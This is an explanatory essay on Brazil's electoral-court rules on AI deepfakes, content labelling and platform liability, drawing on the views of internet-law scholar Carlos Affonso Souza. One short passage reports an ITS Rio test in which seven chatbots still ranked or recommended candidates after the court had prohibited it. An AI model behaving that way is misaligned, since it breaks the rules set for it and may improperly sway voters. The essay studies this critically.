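# Carlos Affonso Souza on generative AI, deepfakes and Brazilian elections

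## Carlos Affonso Souza and the electoral court's decision to regulate AI

Carlos Affonso Souza is a Brazilian scholar of internet law. He directs the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), a research institute he co-founded, and teaches law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). His field became relevant to election campaigns in the early 2020s, when generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request) made it easy to fake a candidate's voice or face. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) responded on 27 February 2024 with Resolution 23.732/2024, which bans deepfakes from campaign material, requires labels on other AI content and places duties on social networks and similar platforms.

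The court uses "synthetic content" to mean images, audio or video created or altered with AI or similar digital technology. "Deepfake" is a narrower term. *Deepfakes*, by Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), uses it for artificial or manipulated media that look highly authentic. Its examples include a WhatsApp message in the voice of an acquaintance who never recorded it, and a viral recording of a candidate who blames digital manipulation. A candidate can also make that claim about a genuine recording. *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, likewise counts public doubt among the dangers, because the mere existence of the technology can feed it. The court's own definition of a deepfake, as translated by the news site The Sociable, covers audio, video or both, and applies to the image or voice of a "living,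 dead or fictitious person".

### Souza, ITS Rio and the Marco Civil

Souza took his master's degree and doctorate in civil law at UERJ. ITS Rio (2022) listed him as a guest lecturer for its postgraduate course in digital law and as a member of the law faculties of both UERJ and PUC-Rio, the city's Catholic university, teaching law and technology, contracts and the history of law. RioMarket's speaker profile, *Carlos Affonso Souza*, describes him as professor of civil and digital law at UERJ, a partner in the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio and a columnist for UOL, a large Brazilian news portal. World Economic Forum's *Carlos Affonso Souza* mentions a visiting professorship at the University of Ottawa, a fellowship with Yale Law School's Information Society Project and a seat on the executive committee of a network of more than 100 internet research centres. ITS Rio also credits him with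 an article on the new role of social media in US elections.

Much of his work concerns the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. An early biographical note in the mailing-list archives of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, describes him as one of the project leads of the initiative behind the law. The Ministry of Justice ran the initiative with a technology centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private university, and they planned to hold an open discussion of internet rights and turn the result into a bill. In *Como o Marco Civil da Internet impulsiona a inovação?*, Souza calls the online consultation unprecedented. He adds that people who talk about digital innovation think of apps and young entrepreneurs and tend to forget that a federal statute also played a part in Brazil. His slides for the Senate, *Marco Civil da Internet*, divide the subject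 under six headings: privacy, freedom of expression, access, civil liability, net neutrality and electronic government.

Civil liability is the heading that matters most for deepfakes. Souza explained his position on it in a September 2013 interview with IHU On-Line (2013), a publication of the Humanitas institute at Unisinos university, while the Marco Civil was still a bill. He said the bill left providers free to remove content before any court order and made only their liability depend on a judge's decision. Without that condition, a provider that wants to avoid liability will delete content at the first complaint, which Souza thought could amount to real censorship. He said the bill aimed to keep subjective questions, such as whether a comment offends someone's honour or whether an image may be shown, from being decided automatically. He saw such automatic decisions as "an important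 restriction" on speech and diversity online. Congress wrote this condition on liability into Article 19 of the law.

Souza was talking about insults and disputed pictures, a decade before the electoral rules on AI, so the interview doesn't show what he thinks about deepfakes. His argument depends on the question being subjective, which is only partly true of fabricated recordings. Whether a candidate spoke certain words is a matter of fact, though a platform cannot always establish it quickly. It takes judgement to decide whether a satirical video made with the same software would deceive anybody, much as in the honour cases he had in mind.

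Others at ITS Rio have addressed deepfakes directly, including a project director who prepared *Aplicação e implicações da IA nas eleições e na disseminação de informações*, a presentation for the Senate. The slides begin with a quotation to the effect that people should stop automatically believing online images and videos, then go year by year, with heavy emphasis on how fast the technology was improving. In 2015 an observer could easily spot an altered picture. By 2016 software could add glasses to a face, and in 2017 the chip company Nvidia brought what the speaker called a leap in quality. The rest of the talk covered deepfakes in wars and elections and initiatives to address them.

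Redson Fernando of ITS Rio and Luiza Bodenmüller of Redes Cordiais, the partner organisation, later wrote ITS Rio's *Guia IA + Eleições* (2026) for journalists. They concluded that the mass use of deepfakes many had forecast for 2024 never came, and that most of the deception relied on older methods, such as clips cut to mislead. They were more worried about 2026, because synthetic content had become much cheaper to make and much harder to tell from the real thing.

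ITS Rio's *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026) also tested whether seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, ranked or recommended candidates when asked voters' questions. The TSE had prohibited this in March 2026. The prohibition was already in force during the May round, but all seven still ranked candidates to some degree, according to the guide.

### Why a court writes campaign rules

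Brazil entrusts its elections to a specialised branch of the judiciary. Its highest court, the TSE, has seven members: three justices of the Supreme Federal Court, two from the Superior Court of Justice and two lawyers. The court runs elections, judges electoral disputes and issues binding campaign rules. A regional electoral court (TRE) in each state hears appeals in municipal cases.

The Elections Law of 1997 gives the TSE its rule-making power. The court may issue the instructions needed to carry out the law, provided that it does so by 5 March of the election year and first hears the political parties in public. These instructions may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law itself lacks. The court could therefore describe a new kind of AI misconduct, but it had to attach that conduct to punishments already in law, which is why the 2024 rules treat a campaign deepfake as a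 form of abuse of power, an existing ground for removing a candidate.

The deadline also puts the rules on a regular schedule. Brazil votes every two years, alternating between municipal and general elections, and the court revises its instructions each time. Resolution 23.610/2019 is the base text on campaign communication, and Resolution 23.732/2024 added articles to it. The court approved 14 new resolutions on various subjects for the 2026 general election, according to Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation.

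Resolution 23.610/2019 governs "electoral propaganda", a neutral term in Brazilian law for campaign communication that seeks votes, online or offline. Official campaigning opens in mid-August of the election year. Before then, politicians may mention a planned candidacy and praise their own qualities, but may not explicitly ask for votes. Anyone who does so, or who spreads electoral content by means the campaign rules forbid, commits early propaganda and risks a fine. A manipulated video released in May could therefore do damage before most of the campaign rules applied to it. Those who drafted the AI rules tried to close this gap.

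### From the fake poll of 2022 to the draft of 2024

Brazilian voters had already encountered this problem during the 2022 general election, when a fake video of *Jornal Nacional*, TV Globo's evening news programme, circulated with false poll results. Such a video can mislead voters without showing a candidate, because it relies on the credibility of a familiar newsroom and reports figures that viewers cannot check themselves.

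Congress had not passed a general statute on AI as the 2024 election approached. Santano explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (2025), an empirical study of the 2024 campaigns, that the TSE stepped in because federal legislation was missing. A late statute might not have helped, because under the constitution a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of its taking effect. Congress would have had to act by October 2023 to cover the October 2024 election, while the court had until March 2024.

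In January 2024 the court put a draft to public hearings. Justice Cármen Lúcia was the rapporteur, the member who prepares the text and proposes a decision on each comment. TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) records her decisions in a table that sets the draft beside the public's proposals and marks each proposal as accepted, partly accepted or refused. The table does not name the proposers, so it cannot show whether Souza or ITS Rio submitted anything, but it is still the best record of what the court considered and turned down.

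The draft's central provision, Article 9-B, required any campaign content fabricated or manipulated with digital technology, including AI, to carry an explicit and prominent notice naming the technology used. This covered creating, replacing, omitting, merging or superimposing images or sounds, as well as changing their speed. For breaches, the draft referred to a provision of the Electoral Code on false video about parties or candidates.

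Cármen Lúcia, the rapporteur, accepted several changes to this article. One replaced the broad opening phrase with "synthetic multimedia content" generated by AI, which narrowed the duty to give notice. Under the draft, a clip that an editor slowed down by hand in ordinary software needed a notice, but under the new wording it arguably did not. Other accepted proposals required the notice to be legible and to appear at the start of the piece. Those proposals kept the draft's broader wording on technology, so she had in effect accepted two different scopes and still had to choose between them in the final text.

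Article 3-C extended the disclosure duty to political content from the months before the campaign, but the draft included little about who had to comply. Contributors variously suggested the advertiser, the person who published the content, the user who spread it and whoever produced it. The rapporteur accepted each of these suggestions in part.

Cármen Lúcia rejected one contributor's proposal to ban, from 1 January until the vote, the use of any automated tool to manipulate images or audio with negative content about candidates. The proposal would have allowed manipulation that promoted a candidate, provided it carried a notice. The final rules prohibit deepfakes that favour a candidacy as well as those that harm one. This seems the sounder choice, since an invented endorsement misleads voters as much as an invented confession does, and a rule against negative content alone would have left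 judges to decide what counts as negative.

She also rejected a broader package that went well beyond fake recordings. It would have required campaigns to tell the public when they used AI to personalise messages, segment voters or analyse their behaviour, and to obtain informed consent from the people affected. Independent auditors would have examined the systems. The package also included a sweeping ban on AI content that might mislead voters, including by "manipulation of opinions", a phrase that could cover much normal campaigning. The table records a single rejection for the whole text, so the audit and consent proposals were rejected along with the ban, which was the weakest part.

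The court was more receptive to proposals on fact-checking. The draft let judges use the verdicts of fact-checking agencies that had agreements with the TSE to assess whether a duty of care had been breached. An accepted amendment specified that this duty applied to candidates, parties, federations and coalitions. The rapporteur partly accepted a proposal that the agencies publish their methods, but rejected one requiring them to prove they had held no government contracts in the previous two years. She also rejected several requests to delete the provision.

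### Adoption

The court approved the resolution on 27 February 2024, a week before its deadline and about seven months before the municipal elections. Reuters' *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents* (2024) reported on 29 February that Justice Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, had said candidates who used AI to attack opponents could lose the right to run, or their office if they had already won it.

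The great advantage of this route was speed, but it also had drawbacks. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, written about the 2026 revision, grants that the court moves relatively fast but objects that the process allows little time for deliberation and leaves critical gaps, such as AI agents that automate malicious tasks and small foreign services with no office in Brazil. Academics and civil society can send comments, but a small group of judges settles the final text and later rules on cases under it. The 2024 table supports part of the complaint. It records the rapporteur's decision on each proposal, but the column for her vote contains only a word or two and no reasons.

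The two-year cycle at least lets the court correct itself quickly. On 2 March 2026 it voted unanimously to add a blackout on altered content from 72 hours before an election until 24 hours after it, as Richter reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (2026).

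## The ban on deepfakes and the duty to label other AI content

Resolution 23.732/2024 regulates AI in campaign material mainly through two articles. Article 9-B lets campaigns use most AI-made content as long as they disclose it. Article 9-C bans deepfakes and some other fabrications, and a candidate who violates it can lose the candidacy or the office. Labeling content does not exempt it from the ban in Article 9-C, so campaigns have to know which article applies before they publish.

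### What campaigns must label

Article 9-B of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) applies when a campaign uses AI-generated "synthetic multimedia content" to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the piece must state explicitly, prominently and accessibly that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and name the technology used. The final text adopts the narrower of the two scopes that Cármen Lúcia had accepted after the public hearings, and covers only AI. A clip slowed down by hand to make an opponent sound drunk therefore needs no notice, though it may well break the rules on falsehood.

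Audio must begin with the notice. A still image must carry it as a watermark and in the audio description. Video needs all three, and printed material needs the notice on every page or side with AI content. The court set no size, wording or duration, so a judge may have to decide whether a faint line in the corner of a screen is prominent enough.

Campaigns do not have to label some routine uses of AI. These include adjusting images or sound to improve quality, and producing logos, short title sequences and other elements of visual identity. Customary marketing devices are also exempt, such as a montage that makes a candidate and a supporter seem to have posed for the same photograph. This last exemption is generous, because the two may never have met. Presumably the court thought voters knew the convention well enough not to be misled.

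A separate rule lets campaigns use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters if they disclose this use, but forbids simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A party's automated assistant can therefore answer questions about its programme, but it may not answer in the first person as the candidate, even when every user knows it is software.

If a campaign ignores the labelling or chatbot rules, the content must be removed or the service stopped immediately. A court can order this, and platforms must also act on their own initiative. Article 3-C extends both the labelling duty and the ban to political content published before the official campaign. It requires platforms to comply, as well as the people and organisations that create or spread the content. Contributors to the hearings had made competing proposals about who should be responsible.

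### What campaigns may not use at all

Article 9-C contains two bans with different conditions. Its opening sentence forbids fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. To apply this ban, a judge has to consider both whether the content is false and whether it could do harm. The second ban, in the paragraph on deepfakes, doesn't require a judge to consider either question.

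That paragraph forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictitious, to harm or favour a candidacy. The ban applies "even with authorisation", so a campaign cannot use a deepfake of a candidate who has agreed to it, or a dead man's voice with his widow's permission. The paragraph does not cover still pictures, but a separate amendment, to Article 10, forbids campaigns to fabricate or doctor images and other media to spread false or seriously decontextualised facts about candidates or the election. A fake video of a person can therefore break these rules without conveying anything false, while a fake photograph cannot.

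A breach of either ban counts as abuse of political power and improper use of the media, and the candidate loses their registration or, after the election, the office. For a challenger who holds no public office, "improper use of the media" is a better label than "abuse of political power". The article also calls for an investigation under the Electoral Code's criminal provision on false videos about parties or candidates. Offenders can still be fined under the Elections Law after the content is taken down.

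Brazil's 1990 law on ineligibility requires judges to weigh the gravity of the circumstances before they find abuse. In practice, this gives them some discretion, even though the text of the ban appears to require that a candidate lose the election over one forbidden clip. A crude video that a hundred people saw, for example, is a weak case for removing a mayor.

Suppose a candidate who has lost their voice clones it with AI, has the clone read a speech they wrote, and opens the recording with a clear notice. The 2024 wording forbids this as a deepfake because it is synthetic audio that reproduces a living person's voice and favours a candidacy. The notice meets the labelling duty, but the ban has no exception for labelled content and applies even if the candidate consents.

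A campaign that uses an AI-made scene of an empty street only has to label it, unless the scene conveys a falsehood, such as a flood that never happened. If the scene is a video with invented pedestrians, the words "fictitious person" could bring it under the deepfake ban, even though the pedestrians resemble nobody. The same scene as a still image would need only a label. The court probably did not mean to treat anonymous passers-by as deepfakes, but the paragraph does not exclude them.

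A colour-corrected photograph normally needs no label, even if the software uses AI, because the exemption covers edits meant to improve image quality. Turning an opponent's skin grey to suggest illness is unlikely to qualify, because it changes what the picture conveys.

### Souza's position and the Brazilian text

Souza took a position on bans and labels as one of seven authors of an international policy brief, *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025), by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues. The recommendations are joint ones, and they address governments in general. The authors want governments to ban misleading AI-generated content that seeks to influence an election, and to require politicians and parties to label other AI-generated images, audio and video. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

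1. Without clear and specific rules, authorities struggle to assign liability, so campaigns, technology companies and voters need to know precisely which uses of AI the law forbids.
2. AI content endangers an election when it misleads people about candidates, campaigns or the electoral process.
3. Labels work only if citizens can easily recognise them.
4. Rules should be proportionate to the risk they seek to prevent, so that they do not significantly restrict political communication.

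Brazil's rules are clear compared with those of the countries the brief describes, many of which have no legal definition of synthetic media. The resolution defines a deepfake, lists exemptions and sets consequences. But its definition is so broad that judges were still arguing over what it covered in the middle of the next campaign.

The premise about misleading content supports only part of Article 9-C. The article's opening ban on fabricated falsehoods is close to what Régis and colleagues recommend. Its deepfake paragraph is broader than their proposed ban because it also covers clips that mislead nobody, but narrower because it leaves out still images.

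The two texts largely agree on labels, but the brief is more demanding. It recommends that governments consult scientific research and the public before settling a label's design, wording, size, duration, position and timing. The TSE dealt with position and timing and left the rest to campaigns. A notice at the start of a video does little for someone who receives only the last ten seconds, so the watermark is the more useful requirement.

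The Brazilian rule looks weakest on proportionality. The brief ends with an example of AI strengthening democracy. During Pakistan's disputed 2024 election, a jailed opposition leader's party used AI to deliver audio messages to voters and mobilise them despite restrictions. Under the 2024 wording of the Brazilian rule, a party that cloned its leader's voice in this way would commit a serious electoral offence, even if the leader approved and the message was accurate. Someone who accepts all four premises could still defend a strict ban by arguing that courts cannot distinguish honest uses of voice cloning from dishonest ones in time, but that is a further argument about enforcement, which the brief does not make.

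The authors also want electoral rules to cover chatbots, because they worry that bots will give voters wrong answers about where to vote or which documents to bring. The TSE's 2024 resolution addressed bots that pose as a real person, so a bot could comply with it and still send voters to the wrong polling station.

### Does the ban catch harmless speech?

There is a good case for banning deepfakes even when the person shown consents. A candidate who approves a flattering fake of themselves gives up their own protection, but voters have had no say. The same problem arises when a supporter agrees to be shown in a crowd they never joined.

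The case for disregarding deception is mostly practical. In a campaign of a few weeks, judges can establish that a voice is synthetic more easily than what listeners believed. Labels also disappear when people crop or re-record a clip. And some deepfakes do harm without fooling anyone, which a "made with AI" label would not undo. Régis and colleagues point to pornographic deepfakes of five female candidates in Brazil's 2024 elections, and note that such material often discourages women from taking public roles.

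These arguments are much weaker when candidates make fun of themselves. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) describes a video shared by Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, in which AI made him dance to his campaign song in a series of locations. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024) discusses a self-parody of this kind, in which a clearly manipulated candidate only dances, and concludes that it challenges the idea that deepfakes are necessarily harmful. Such a video is still synthetic, shows a living person and favours a candidacy, so Article 9-C, read literally, treats it the same way as a forged confession.

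Satire by opponents and comedians is the more sensitive matter, because ridicule of politicians is a normal part of campaigning. Neither article makes an exception for it. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court struck down provisions of the Elections Law that had restricted broadcasters from ridiculing candidates during a campaign, so a judge has strong constitutional grounds for reading the deepfake ban narrowly in such cases. Satirists would still learn only after publishing whether a judge will read it that way. A narrow reading also would not protect every clip that its maker calls a joke, since a realistic fake can circulate among people who never learn that it is fake.

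Invented characters raise a further problem. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's 2026 elections are its first real stress test for AI regulation* reports on an AI-made woman whose political videos are estimated to have reached 100 million people, with at least twelve passing a million views. Fernanda Rodrigues, a researcher at the Brazilian internet-policy institute IRIS, says the character produces an artificial "sense of recognition and belonging" and connects with many of the current government's voters. The best argument for including fictitious persons in the ban is that such a character can influence voters without impersonating anyone. However, the creator denies any electoral purpose, and the ban applies only to content intended to harm or favour a candidacy. The term "fictitious persons" could also cover more ordinary campaign material. According to Data Privacy Brasil, city council candidates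 used AI in 2024 to narrate their campaign videos. A synthetic narrator is arguably the voice of a fictitious person.

In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the electoral law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes object that the rules treat similar situations differently. A deepfake in the older sense began with a real video, in which software swapped a face or a voice. Generative AI now produces the same result without a base video. They argue that this makes the division between deepfakes and other AI content inadequate. A voter cannot tell from the finished clip which method its maker used.

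The 2024 wording partly answers this objection. It covers content that software has "generated or manipulated" and applies to creating a person's image as well as altering one, so on this reading it doesn't matter which method was used. But the rules remain inconsistent in other ways. A still image of a candidate embracing a rival may need only a label if it conveys no false fact, or no label if it counts as a customary montage, while a three-second video of the same embrace could lead to the candidate losing their registration. Video is more persuasive, which justifies some difference in treatment, but hardly one this large.

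The strict rule is easiest to defend for hostile deepfakes of real people, because the victim has not consented and a correction rarely reaches as many people as the fake. Labelled deepfakes that people make of themselves, and fictional characters who don't resemble any real person, are much harder to justify banning.

### How the line moved in 2026

The court tightened the rules in March 2026 by adopting a blackout for the few days around election day. Richter reported that the blackout prohibits candidates and parties from posting altered content on social media that uses candidates' images or voices. Since Article 9-C already banned deepfakes all year, it matters mainly for material that a label would otherwise make lawful, such as an AI-generated still picture of a candidate.

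The timing makes sense because a fake released two days before a vote leaves little time for a denial, let alone a court ruling. Régis and colleagues describe audio recordings of two opposition figures that surfaced near the end of Gabon's 2023 campaign. The president accused the opposition of fomenting an uprising, the opposition called the recordings an "infamous use of AI", and voters had to choose between the two accounts. A blackout deters campaigns that have something to lose, but it does less to stop anonymous recordings and doesn't help voters decide whether a recording is genuine.

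A later case tested the ban itself. It concerned an AI video in which former president Jair Bolsonaro backed his son Flávio, who was running for president. The Supreme Federal Court had sentenced the elder Bolsonaro to prison in 2025 for plotting a coup. The video carried a notice disclosing the use of AI, but the Liberal Party (PL), to which both men belong, still faced punishment for it. Santos (2026), in *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake*, framed the question as whether the rules forbid such a video even without deceit.

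The wording of Article 9-C favoured punishment. The video used AI to reproduce a living person's image and voice to help a candidate, and neither the notice nor any permission from Bolsonaro could exempt it. An exception for labelled endorsements would also encourage every party to produce them. But viewers could tell from the notice what they were watching, and the video did not misrepresent Bolsonaro's position, since he really did support his son's candidacy. As with the Pakistani messages that Souza and his co-authors had counted among the benefits of AI, a party used the technology to speak for a leader who could not campaign freely.

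Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, called the judges to a private meeting on 18 August to settle how the court would handle deepfakes, and they made no official statement afterwards, according to *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições* (Richter, 2026). Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 electoral cases, including some over simulated endorsements and nonexistent polls. Correio do Povo's *TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais* expected the court to uphold the ban even for content that carried a notice.

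On 1 September the court decided not to punish the party. Kalleo Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, reported for the legal news site JOTA that most of the judges held that a deepfake must have a degree of realism and verisimilitude. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, noted that the court had defined deepfakes and then found that the election's most talked-about alleged deepfake did not meet the definition.

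The 2024 paragraph does not mention realism. By adding it, the court brought the legal term closer to ordinary usage, in which a deepfake is a fake that looks or sounds authentic, and restored some of the connection to deception that the paragraph had removed. Cartoonish avatars and obvious parodies now have a much better defence, and the dancing candidate probably does too. The candidate who clones their own voice gains little, because a good clone is realistic with or without a notice. A poor clone might pass, which is an odd result for a candidate who lost their voice, but it follows from a test based on how convincing the fake is.

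The new test is fairer to satire than the literal text, but less predictable. Realism is a matter of degree, and viewers differ in how quickly they spot a fake, particularly on a small screen or in a poor copy. Judges who agree that realism matters could still disagree about a particular clip. Platforms must remove unlawful material without waiting for a court, so they have to make the same assessment about clips nobody has studied. In 2013 Souza objected to automatic decisions on similarly subjective questions about insults and disputed photographs.

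## What the rules require of platforms

Until 2024, Brazilian law rarely required platforms to make such assessments. Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. In 2024 the TSE dropped the court-order requirement for several kinds of electoral content, including unlabelled AI material, and in 2025 the Supreme Federal Court narrowed Article 19.

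### Article 19 and the reasons for it

Before the Marco Civil, a platform that ignored a complaint risked paying damages, so companies had a reason to delete anything people complained about. An early draft of the law kept a form of this system, known as notice and takedown, but the drafters switched to the court-order rule during the second public consultation. That rule did not cover copyright, which the law left to separate legislation, or private sexual images, which a platform must remove once the person shown complains.

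Marcelo Guedes Nunes, a lawyer and president of the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, made the statistical case for the rule at a Supreme Federal Court hearing in March 2023, transcribed in ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação*. His team had studied more than 9,000 internet liability suits filed in five states between 2009 and 2019. After 2014 the number of suits grew more slowly, and the median time to judgment fell from three years to one year and one month. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Article 19 from that of judges getting used to such cases. Thirteen months is also much longer than an election campaign, so electoral courts have their own faster procedure.

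Miguel Novaes, a lawyer for the Workers' Party (PT), described at the same hearing how that procedure worked in 2018 and 2022. Campaign staff collected links to false posts, lawyers took them to the TSE, and the platforms obeyed its removal orders, even when the court began setting deadlines as short as an hour. Novaes still thought the system had failed, because companies could wait for an order while a post spread and were not liable for the delay.

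Fabro Steibel, the executive director of ITS Rio, defended Article 19 on technical grounds. He argued that software moderates well when it can recognise content without context, such as copied films or sexually explicit images. It does badly with praise for terrorism, because a moderator has to know who is speaking, where and with what intention. When moderation is unreliable, increasing it deletes more lawful speech, and Steibel thought the law was right to hold the author responsible rather than the platform. Anderson Schreiber, speaking for a civil liability clinic at UERJ, opposed the rule and argued that no other Brazilian business enjoyed such immunity. He also doubted that platforms would delete too much, since they earn money from keeping posts online.

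Souza belongs to both institutions, so neither speech is evidence of his own view. However, *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil* cites a 2017 article on the law's creation and impact that he wrote with Steibel and Ronaldo Lemos.

### The duties in Articles 9-D and 9-E

Article 9-D of the 2024 resolution applies to any platform that allows political or electoral content. These platforms must adopt and publish measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of "notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts" that could harm the integrity of the election. The TSE requires the measures to include suitable terms of use, working complaint channels, and preventive and corrective action that extends to recommendation systems. Platforms must disclose the results. In each election year, they must also assess how their services affect the integrity of the vote, including the risk of political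 violence against women, and act on the risks they find.

Most of these duties concern how a company runs its service, but some concern particular posts. A platform may not sell promotion in feeds or search results for the falsehoods the article describes. If the platform detects such content or a user reports it, the platform must immediately block access to it, stop promoting it and stop paying its author. It must also investigate the accounts behind the content. A judge can order the platform to promote a correction free of charge, with the same reach as the original advertisement. Under the article, these duties come from the platform's social function and "duty of care", and they don't depend on notice from a court.

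In response to the new rules, Google announced that it would stop accepting political advertisements in Brazil in May 2024, when the resolutions for that year's election took effect, according to Itabira Online. Morais and Tonin worry about the resolution's effect on free expression, but they count its public repositories of political advertising among the improvements. Google would have nothing to list in these repositories if it sold no political advertising.

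Article 9-E adds the liability. During the electoral period, a platform shares civil and administrative liability if it does not immediately remove content and accounts in five "cases of risk":

- antidemocratic acts that amount to certain crimes, such as an attempted coup
- notoriously untrue or gravely decontextualised facts that affect the integrity of the election, including voting and counting
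- grave and immediate threats of violence against electoral staff and prosecutors, or against the judiciary's buildings
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi ideology
- content made or altered with digital technology, including AI, that breaks the labelling rules.

The rule sets no starting point for "immediately." The duty could begin when content is posted, which would require a platform to check everything users upload. Diogo Rais, an electoral law specialist, told the 2023 hearing that people were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. It would be more workable to use the starting point in Article 9-D, which would require the platform to act once it detects the content or receives a complaint. But Article 9-D concerns falsehoods, so a judge would have to extend its test to content that lacks a label.

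The fifth case also has an odd gap, because it covers material that breaks the labelling rules but does not mention the separate ban on deepfakes. A deepfake with a proper notice therefore falls outside it, even though the campaign that made the clip could have its candidate disqualified. The platform would share liability only if the clip fitted another case, for instance by including false claims about the voting machines.

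The resolution also tries to prevent repeated disputes over the same lies about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts. Once the full TSE has ruled on an item, lower electoral judges must apply the ruling to identical or substantially similar copies, including copies edited to evade detection. A judge may give the platform less than 24 hours to comply. The court keeps its rulings, including those that refuse removal, in a public database, where platforms must report that they have complied.

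### One unlabelled video under both rules

Suppose that in September a mayoral challenger's campaign posts an AI video of a flooded avenue. The video lacks the required notice, but it is neither false nor a deepfake, because the avenue floods every summer and nobody appears in the scene. The mayor's campaign reports it on Monday morning.

If only Article 19 applied, the platform could remove the video under its own terms or leave it up, and it would become liable only if it missed a court's deadline for removal. The mayor's lawyers would have to go to a judge and identify the exact post, and the judge would have to find it unlawful and set the deadline. If the order arrived on Wednesday and the platform obeyed it in time, the company would owe nothing for the two days before the order, however many people had watched.

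Under Article 9-E, the platform's staff have to work out on Monday whether AI made the scene, whether the post is campaign material and whether an exemption from labelling applies. If the video needed a label, the platform must take it down at once. If it waits for Wednesday's order, the mayor can argue that it became jointly liable with the challenger on Monday.

It is less clear what the platform would then owe. Civil liability means paying compensation, and the mayor would struggle to prove a loss from a picture that was not deceptive and only lacked a label. Article 9-E sets no fine of its own for administrative liability. The risk from a single video is therefore modest, but a large platform must make the same decision about thousands of posts, and deleting them is the cheapest way to avoid liability.

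If the challenger had posted the video in June, before the official campaign, the duty to label it would still have applied. But the mayor would have had a much weaker claim against the platform, because the joint liability in Article 9-E covers only the electoral period.

### Souza on speed and excessive removal

Souza discussed duties of this kind on 7 August 2023, when he spoke for ITS Rio before the Council for Social Communication, an advisory body of Congress. His speech, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), concerned Bill 2630, a proposed law on platforms, and came more than six months before the electoral resolution. Orlando Silva, the bill's rapporteur in the lower house, said at the same meeting that his text borrowed a duty of care from German law and the analysis of systemic risks from the European Union's Digital Services Act. Both ideas later appeared in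 some form in Article 9-D.

Souza supported the bill and said the Marco Civil needed updating, though he valued it as a law of general principles that courts could still apply to a changed internet. His main worry about content removal was that the draft set few requirements for user complaints. He warned that if a bare complaint could expose a company to liability, platforms would remove too much and unduly restrict free expression. He wanted the law to require users to explain why they thought a post was harmful.

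This differs from his position in 2013, when he defended holding platforms liable only after a court order. Ten years later, he was willing to discuss a system in which complaints had legal consequences, as long as they included reasons. He was concerned about careless deletion both times.

He also wanted platforms to act faster and more forcefully against disinformation. The bill extended parliamentary immunity, which protects members of Congress from liability for what they say in office, to their posts on social networks. Souza feared that companies would read this as a ban on moderating politicians' accounts, some of which serve disinformation campaigns. He proposed an addition to make clear that the bill's moderation procedures still applied to these accounts. He thought it wasn't enough for the TSE to punish politicians afterwards, and that platforms also had to be able to act, openly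 and with due process for the user.

Articles 9-D and 9-E provide the speed Souza asked for but few of the safeguards. The resolution requires accessible and effective complaint channels, but it doesn't require users to give reasons for their complaints. The two articles also give the author of a deleted post no right to an explanation or an appeal to the platform. By the standard Souza applied to the bill, that is a serious omission. Users who complain about an AI video should at least say what looks synthetic and why the material counts as campaigning. Otherwise, moderators will have little to go on except who complained.

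Others at the 2023 hearing thought the danger was exaggerated. Daniel Dias, who drew on discussions at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, cited research on copyright complaints in the United States. It found clear over-removal in automated systems but no proof of it where people reviewed the complaints. This is somewhat reassuring for a small platform with human reviewers, but much less so for a large one during a national campaign, when software has to do most of the sorting.

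### Whether the court had the power

In his 2023 speech, Souza also discussed the TSE's authority, praising the court for treating social networks as media under Complementary Law 64, the 1990 law on ineligibility, when it judged abuse by politicians. In 2021, for example, the TSE removed Fernando Francischini from office as a state deputy in Paraná over a live Facebook broadcast with false claims about voting machines. The punishment for deepfakes in the 2024 resolution depends on this line of cases because the resolution treats deepfakes as improper use of the media.

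He favoured the comparison with the media only for applying that one law, and he welcomed the bill because it would put the court's practice into legislation. Punishing a candidate for abusing a network is also different from holding the network liable, so someone could accept the first as ordinary interpretation of a statute and still reject Article 9-E.

The TSE's instructions may carry out the Elections Law but may not restrict rights or add penalties, and the objection to Article 9-E rests on that limit. Congress had already decided in two statutes when platforms are liable for users' posts. The Marco Civil made them liable only if they disobeyed a court order. The Elections Law similarly penalises hosts of campaign material that fail to act after notice of an electoral court's decision, and since 2017 it has expressly required a specific court order before a platform owes damages for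 promoted content. On this view, the resolution created liability that both statutes excluded. It also left companies to interpret phrases such as "gravely decontextualised" without a court's help.

The TSE relied in its preamble on the Electoral Code and two articles of the Elections Law. One of these, Article 57-J, requires the court to regulate online campaigning in line with the technology that exists at each election. This is a good answer to the complaint that Congress never mentioned deepfakes, but a poor one on liability, because the provisions the court must regulate under Article 57-J include those that require a judicial decision first.

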